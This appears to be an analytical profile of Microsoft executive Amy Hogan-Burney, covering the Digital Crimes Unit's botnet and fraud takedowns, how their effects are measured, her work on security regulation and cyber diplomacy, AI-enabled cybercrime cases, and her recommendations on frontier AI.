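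Two years after the order, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80 percent. Police contributed to the drop. In July 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an international operation that took down 593 of 690 suspicious addresses.

The 80 percent figure is difficult to check, because Fortra sells the product and didn't explain how it counts copies. Recorded Future (2022), a company that tracks malicious servers, found 3,691 Cobalt Strike control servers in 2021, more than for any other tool or malware. Its *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reported that Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of the control servers for tools of its kind in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. That share fell partly because the company tracked more tools, and detections of Cobalt Strike itself fell only slightly.

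These counts include legitimate copies, and the last comparison covers only a year, so they don't disprove Fortra's figure. But they are a reason for caution about how far the threat has shrunk. Three other tools, RedGuard, Ligolo and Supershell, became much more common in 2025, and some criminals may have switched to them.

### Fake support calls and fake accounts

The next two cases came after Hogan-Burney's move to CPP. On 19 October 2023 she announced that Microsoft had worked with Amazon and Indian police against tech-support fraud, in which callers pose as a company's support staff and charge people to fix computers that have nothing wrong with them. This was part of the unit's deterrence work. The companies supplied evidence, and the police raided call centres. Seizing domains does little to stop a fraud that salaried staff carry out by phone. Microsoft's case list also omits this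 action, so it doesn't show how many people the courts convicted or whether victims got money back.

On 13 December 2023 she announced an action against Storm-1152, Microsoft's name for a group in Vietnam that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts and had created about 750 million of them. The group also sold ways to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to check that a visitor is human. Its customers included Octo Tempest, a gang also known as Scattered Spider, which used the accounts for extortion. Microsoft's case list dates the action to September 2023, but National Law Review's *Kudos to Microsoft's Takedown of Storm-1152* (2023) reports that the group's websites were seized in December under an order from a New York federal court.

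Microsoft says that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60 percent. This figure is more useful than a count of websites because it measures the supply of accounts that criminals need. But the drop reflects new detection technology as well as the lawsuit. Microsoft doesn't give the period it compared, and nobody outside the company can repeat the count.

The sellers violated the court's injunction by reopening their marketplace at a new domain. Microsoft obtained another order and seized that domain too, as Cahill (2024), the law firm that handled the case, announced in July 2024.

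### How to tell whether a takedown worked

Seized domains are the easiest result to count. The count measures how much the unit did, but it may have little to do with how much crime the unit prevented, because a criminal can buy another domain for a few dollars.

The time criminals need to recover is more informative. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) measured it for websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. After a global takedown, some operators gave up. Among those who returned, the median time from registering a new domain to having a working site was eight hours, and the average was 59 hours because a few took far longer. These figures leave out the time operators spent deciding what to do before they registered the domain. Botnets should take longer to rebuild, since their operators also have to regain contact with the infected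 computers. Trickbot had new servers within days but needed a few weeks to launch new attacks.

Infections are a more direct measure of harm. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites an earlier study by Edwards and colleagues of internet providers whose networks sent spam, which found that most botnet takedowns had little effect after six weeks. ZLoader disappeared for about 17 months, a much better result.

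Microsoft has good data on infections because infected machines connect to its sinkholes, but the data can be misleading. In the Cobalt Strike case, the company reported that the number of infected addresses had dropped by roughly two-thirds. That count covered victims of servers on the domains it had seized, so it wouldn't include anyone the same gang infected through a new server in Russia.

Arrests can remove the people who would otherwise rebuild, but they depend on the police and often come years later. In the Trickbot case, police arrested two programmers, but the management stayed in place.

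Victims care most about their losses, but the cases' effect on those losses is the hardest result to measure. Universal Health Services, an American hospital company, put its losses from a single Ryuk attack at $67 million, so preventing even one such attack could justify a lot of legal work. But nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen, and Microsoft hasn't published figures comparing losses before and after any of these cases.

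Nearly all the favourable numbers come from Microsoft or its partners. Independent researchers are less enthusiastic. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) concluded that law enforcement actions often have only a temporary effect. Both views can be right, because Microsoft usually measures the first weeks or months and the servers it attacked, while outsiders tend to look at what the criminals did next. The unit seems to interrupt criminals reliably but rarely stop them. Interruption is still useful when it protects an election or gives a hospital time to fix its systems.

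### Giving up on the full takedown

Hogan-Burney has lowered her expectations. In 2021 she still hoped to eliminate Trickbot, but in 2025 she said on Afternoon Cyber Tea that there was "no way that we are disrupting these networks in totality". She explained that when she started, the criminals' servers were in the United States, and the unit could seize them, identify the victims and move on to the next case, but the networks had since become too large and too spread out for that.

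She remembers the early days as a little easier than they were. Microsoft needed a series of lawsuits against the Kelihos botnet, beginning in 2011, and the Necurs operation covered 35 countries. She didn't claim a final victory then either, saying of Necurs in March 2020, "We've cut off their arms, for a while." She later came to expect disrupted networks to return in every large case, and stopped seeing a return as a sign that the work was unfinished. "Advanced persistent disruption", once a joke about Trickbot, had become the unit's name for its ordinary work.

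Two arrangements make this practical. One is the court monitor, apparently another name for a special master, who can approve further seizures after the main order. Nearly all the cases in which Microsoft mentions a monitor involve hackers working for governments, who are unlikely to stop after losing some domains. The monitor in the case against Strontium, a Russian group that Microsoft first sued in 2016, served until March 2025.

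The other is a programme that Microsoft calls Statutory Automated Disruption, which it uses against Cobalt Strike. The statute in the name is probably copyright law. Christopher Coy, another member of the unit, built a system that automatically notifies hosting companies when one of their addresses should come down. The crawler finds servers and the watermarks identify cracked copies, so most of the process can run without a lawyer drafting each request. This is close to what Hogan-Burney had asked for in 2021.

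Once detected, unauthorised Cobalt Strike servers now stay online for less than a week on average in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) attributes the faster takedowns largely to automated identification, checking and notices. But a notice works only if the hosting company cooperates, and automation can send mistaken notices as quickly as correct ones. Coy worried most that criminals sometimes run their tools on an innocent company's server, so he checked the criteria for each takedown to avoid shutting down a legitimate business.

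## Leading Customer Security and Trust

Hogan-Burney took over Customer Security and Trust (CST) from Tom Burt between October 2023, when Burt still had the job, and April 2025. On 23 April 2025 she signed an article as "Vice President, Customer Security & Trust". Her co-author, Bret Arsenault, signed as a corporate vice president, a higher rank at Microsoft, so "corporate" was probably not left out of her title by mistake. She was a corporate vice president by October, when she and the company's chief information security officer, Igor Tsyganskiy, introduced the Digital Defense Report, Microsoft's yearly survey of threats (2025). She appears to have run the division as a vice president first and received the corporate title around that summer.

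Microsoft's author page for Amy Hogan-Burney doesn't show when she took her current job, because it puts her current title on nearly all her old articles, including the ZLoader announcement of April 2022, when she ran the Digital Crimes Unit (DCU). An older Microsoft listing still has one of her 2023 articles under her previous title, general manager of Cybersecurity Policy and Protection. Because the author page uses her current title, it is good evidence of who has the job now, and it still lists her as corporate vice president.

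### What the division covers

The division seems to have had a wider remit under Burt. Its staff made sure products followed the company's internal security rules, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Tom Burt* (2019), a witness biography. The World Economic Forum's undated biography, *Tom Burt*, adds trade compliance and the Law Enforcement and National Security team, where Hogan-Burney started at Microsoft, to the division's responsibilities.

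Microsoft's *Customer Security and Trust* now lists three parts of the organization: the DCU; the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, which follows hacking and influence campaigns by governments; and the Cybersecurity Policy and Diplomacy team, which deals with regulators and international bodies. This public summary probably leaves some staff out. Ann Johnson, who interviewed Hogan-Burney on Afternoon Cyber Tea in November 2025, also described getting legal advice from her team.

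Hogan-Burney speaks for Microsoft on security, but other executives are responsible for the security of the company and its products. Charlie Bell ran product security until February 2026, when Hayete Gallot came from Google to replace him, as Redmond Magazine's *Gallot Returns to Microsoft to Lead Security* (2026) reported.

This has sometimes been an awkward position. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and Microsoft left an inaccurate explanation of how the key was stolen on its website for about six months. In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that studied major incidents, reported that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture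 "was inadequate and requires an overhaul".

The report gives governments grounds to be sceptical when any Microsoft executive advises them on security, though Hogan-Burney didn't run the systems that failed and there is no reason to blame her for the failures. She told Johnson that Microsoft's senior leaders now work on cybersecurity almost daily and that its board of directors is directly engaged. The review board had asked for that kind of attention, but her description is the company's own account.

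### More than 100 sets of rules

"It's kind of a mess out there," Hogan-Burney said of cybersecurity regulation in the same interview. She counted more than 100 regulations that are in force or will be within three to five years. Companies used to follow voluntary technical standards, and now they increasingly have to follow laws.

She sees three difficulties with regulation. New rules arrive faster than before and leave less time to prepare. They also differ by region, each with its own definition of critical infrastructure, security requirements and deadlines for reporting an attack. And regulators have begun to hold executives and directors personally accountable, where they once accepted a completed checklist.

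Reporting deadlines are an example of the fragmentation she describes. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers essential services, requires a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident. The GDPR allows 72 hours for a breach of personal data. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives listed companies four business days, counted from when they decide that the incident matters to investors. A single attack can trigger all three, and the people needed to stop it may also have to write the reports.

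Hogan-Burney wants governments to align these rules. Meanwhile, she advises companies to find the "high watermark", a level of security strict enough to satisfy several regulators, and to automate their reporting. She also wants them to talk to regulators early, which Microsoft does through a working group on cyber resilience in Europe.

Microsoft would save money if the rules matched, but so would smaller companies, which complicated rules hurt more than large ones. Hogan-Burney made this point herself, saying that many of Microsoft's customers lack the lawyers and engineers that help Microsoft cope.

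Her argument is weaker because she doesn't say how strict the common rules should be. Governments could agree on lenient rules as easily as strict ones, and the 2023 intrusion happened while companies were mostly following the older, voluntary standards.

### Diplomacy and hackers for hire

Hogan-Burney describes cyber diplomacy as an attempt to prevent conflict online, as ordinary diplomacy does on land. She argues that companies belong in it because they hold most of the critical infrastructure that governments might attack. She also thinks a lack of agreed rules is dangerous, because whatever governments get away with becomes normal.

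Microsoft supports the Paris Call, a 2018 declaration on security in cyberspace that governments and companies can both sign, and takes part in discussions at the United Nations. Microsoft's *Cybersecurity Policy and Diplomacy* describes other projects, such as the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, whose more than 160 signatories promise to oppose attacks on innocent civilians. Microsoft is also working with the Red Cross on a digital emblem, an online equivalent of the red cross that marks hospitals and ambulances as protected in war.

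Her argument is a good reason to consult companies, because diplomats can't write workable rules about attacks on power grids without asking the people who run the software. It is a weaker reason to give companies a say in the rules, because they answer to shareholders and sell to many of the governments involved. These agreements are also voluntary, and Russia and China have not signed the Paris Call. They are unlikely to see Microsoft as neutral, since the state hackers on its list of cases since 2018 all work for Russia, China, Iran or North Korea.

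Hogan-Burney has also campaigned against "cyber mercenaries", companies that sell hacking tools or services, mostly to governments. In April 2023 she announced principles under which technology companies would secure their products against these firms and work to shrink their market. The same day, Microsoft and the Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, published findings on QuaDream, an Israeli company whose spyware had infected the phones of journalists and opposition politicians. She returned to the subject in July 2024, and Microsoft's full Digital Defense Report (2025) has a section on it.

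The case for restraining such firms rests partly on who their customers are and partly on how the firms make money. They profit from unrepaired software flaws, so they have a reason to keep the flaws secret, which leaves everyone else who uses the software exposed. Police forces reply that they need these tools for suspects whose messages are encrypted. A warrant served on a company, the kind of request Hogan-Burney used to handle, doesn't help if the company can't read the messages either. Principles for technology companies can't settle that dispute, because governments are the buyers.

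### Basic defences

In Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), Hogan-Burney reported that extortion or ransomware drove at least 52 percent of attacks with a known motive, while espionage alone accounted for 4 percent. She told Johnson that deceiving people, often with an emailed link, was still one of the main ways into a network.

Hogan-Burney argues that AI makes ordinary precautions more urgent because it lets criminals produce deceptions in bulk and in more languages. Her team made the 2025 report shorter and plainer, with ten main recommendations. She hoped readers would use these as a checklist and that the data would look different a year later. The figures on motives don't show how many attacks the checklist would have stopped, but following it costs little compared with the losses from a single ransomware attack.

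### AI in the Digital Crimes Unit's cases

Steven Masada runs the DCU within Hogan-Burney's division and signed all its announcements on Microsoft's blog from November 2024 to October 2026. Hogan-Burney discusses the unit's work in interviews, but Masada's team is responsible for the cases.

This work came to include AI partly because criminals began stealing access to AI services. In December 2024 the unit sued ten unnamed people over a network Microsoft calls Storm-2139, which used customers' exposed login details to get into these services, including Microsoft's own, and sold the access. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. A Virginia court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their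 names to protect possible criminal investigations.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reports that after the seizure, suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. Microsoft considers this evidence of deterrence. The reaction suggests that the group was rattled, but the company's case list includes no arrests.

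Callers in India posed as Microsoft support staff to scam older people in Japan. The network used AI to find likely victims, produce false warnings and translate them into Japanese. Japan's Cybercrime Control Center, a nonprofit, gave the DCU information that helped it trace the people behind the calls. On 28 May 2025, India's Central Bureau of Investigation raided 19 locations, arrested six people and closed two call centres, according to Microsoft's *Cross-border collaboration* (2025).

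About 200 people had fallen victim, roughly 90 percent of them over 50. Hogan-Burney said that authorities had recovered $1.3 million that could go back to victims, or about $6,500 per victim. Since its 2023 work with Amazon, the unit had shifted its focus from individual call centres to the network's organisers and suppliers.

By 2026 the unit was using AI itself. In the StealC and Amadey case that June, investigators used Microsoft's Copilot assistant to ask questions about the malware in plain English instead of reading through all the code. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) says that this cut hours or days of work to minutes and helped reveal the shared infrastructure that the racketeering claim was based on. Combining data also mattered, since Europol had been investigating StealC while Microsoft tracked Amadey, and Microsoft doesn't separate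 this effect from Copilot's. Because Microsoft sells Copilot, figures on how often the assistant was wrong would help readers judge its account.

By the time it announced the case, Microsoft had identified more than 18,000 victims' computers and cut off the criminals' access to them. That is about an eighth of the 140,000 infections linked to the two programs in early May.

The EvilTokens case in September 2026 was the unit's first against what it calls an "end-to-end AI-enabled cybercrime service". Greig (2026) reported in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* that subscribers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month for AI tools that helped them commit fraud through stolen email accounts. Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 accounts at over 10,000 organisations. Microsoft and Health-ISAC won a court order, and the operation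 seized 50 websites and disabled 150 more domains. London police arrested two men and released them on bail while the investigation continued.

EvilTokens had been running for about seven months, whereas Trickbot was four years old when Microsoft first went to court against it. It is too early to know whether EvilTokens will return under another name.

Most of the unit's other recent targets also sold services to criminals:

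| Announced | Target | Result Microsoft reports |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lumma Stealer, password-stealing malware | About 2,300 domains seized, after 394,000 infections in two months |
| September 2025 | RaccoonO365, a phishing service | 338 domains seized; arrests in Nigeria that December |
| January 2026 | RedVDS, which rented out virtual computers | Marketplace taken offline, after about $70 million in US fraud losses |
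| March 2026 | Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service | 330 domains seized; an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023 |
| May 2026 | Fox Tempest, which made malware look like verified software | Infrastructure seized; access to Microsoft's signing service restricted |

Greig describes EvilTokens as the unit's 40th court-authorised disruption. Microsoft had won orders in 24 cases by May 2022, so if both counts use the same definition, the pace has risen from about two a year to nearly four.

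### Five recommendations on frontier AI

Hogan-Burney set out her views on frontier AI, the most capable models available at a given time, in Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility*, published on 1 May 2026. Anthropic had recently announced Claude Mythos Preview, and she took it as a sign that AI was speeding up the discovery of software flaws. Whether attackers or defenders gained more would depend, she wrote, on choices that companies and governments make now. She made five recommendations:

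1. Organisations should keep up basic practices such as installing updates quickly, limiting who has access to what, and requiring more than a password to log in.
2. Developers should test powerful models against realistic misuse and release them in stages, starting with trusted defenders. Companies that deploy the models should keep watching for abuse afterwards.
3. Software makers should rank flaws by the danger they pose instead of counting them, and make somebody responsible for each repair.
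4. Governments and companies should put more money and people into fixing flaws, especially in open-source software, which small teams or volunteers often maintain.
5. Countries should cooperate on risk testing, on the disclosure of flaws and on help for places with few security staff.

Staged release gives defenders a head start, which makes sense if a model can find flaws faster than people can repair them. It also suits Microsoft, which takes part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Both programmes give selected defenders early access, while competitors outside them have to wait. Hogan-Burney names both programmes but doesn't say who should decide which defenders to trust.

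Her first recommendation includes "trusted cloud environments", which Microsoft sells. The company also has a security business, and Chambers's *Microsoft to showcase AI-first security at RSAC 2026* describes its plans to demonstrate AI security products at an industry conference in March 2026. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and much of it is standard among security experts. But the article doesn't emphasize that a customer could follow it without buying anything more from Microsoft.

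The call for faster repairs follows from the fact that finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Hogan-Burney warned that a surge of AI-discovered flaws could overwhelm the existing processes for sorting and disclosing them. AI may help with the repairs too. She pointed to the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI found and fixed flaws in open-source software. She gave no figures for how far repairs had already fallen behind.

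A large backlog would also weaken the case for relying on staged release, since a head start does little to help defenders who can't finish repairs before similar models become widely available. Hogan-Burney wrote that repair still depends largely on human judgment and time, and she asked governments to pay for extra help when discoveries surge. Microsoft already contributes to several funds for open-source maintainers. Her article includes no estimate of how much more money they need and no deadline for repairs.
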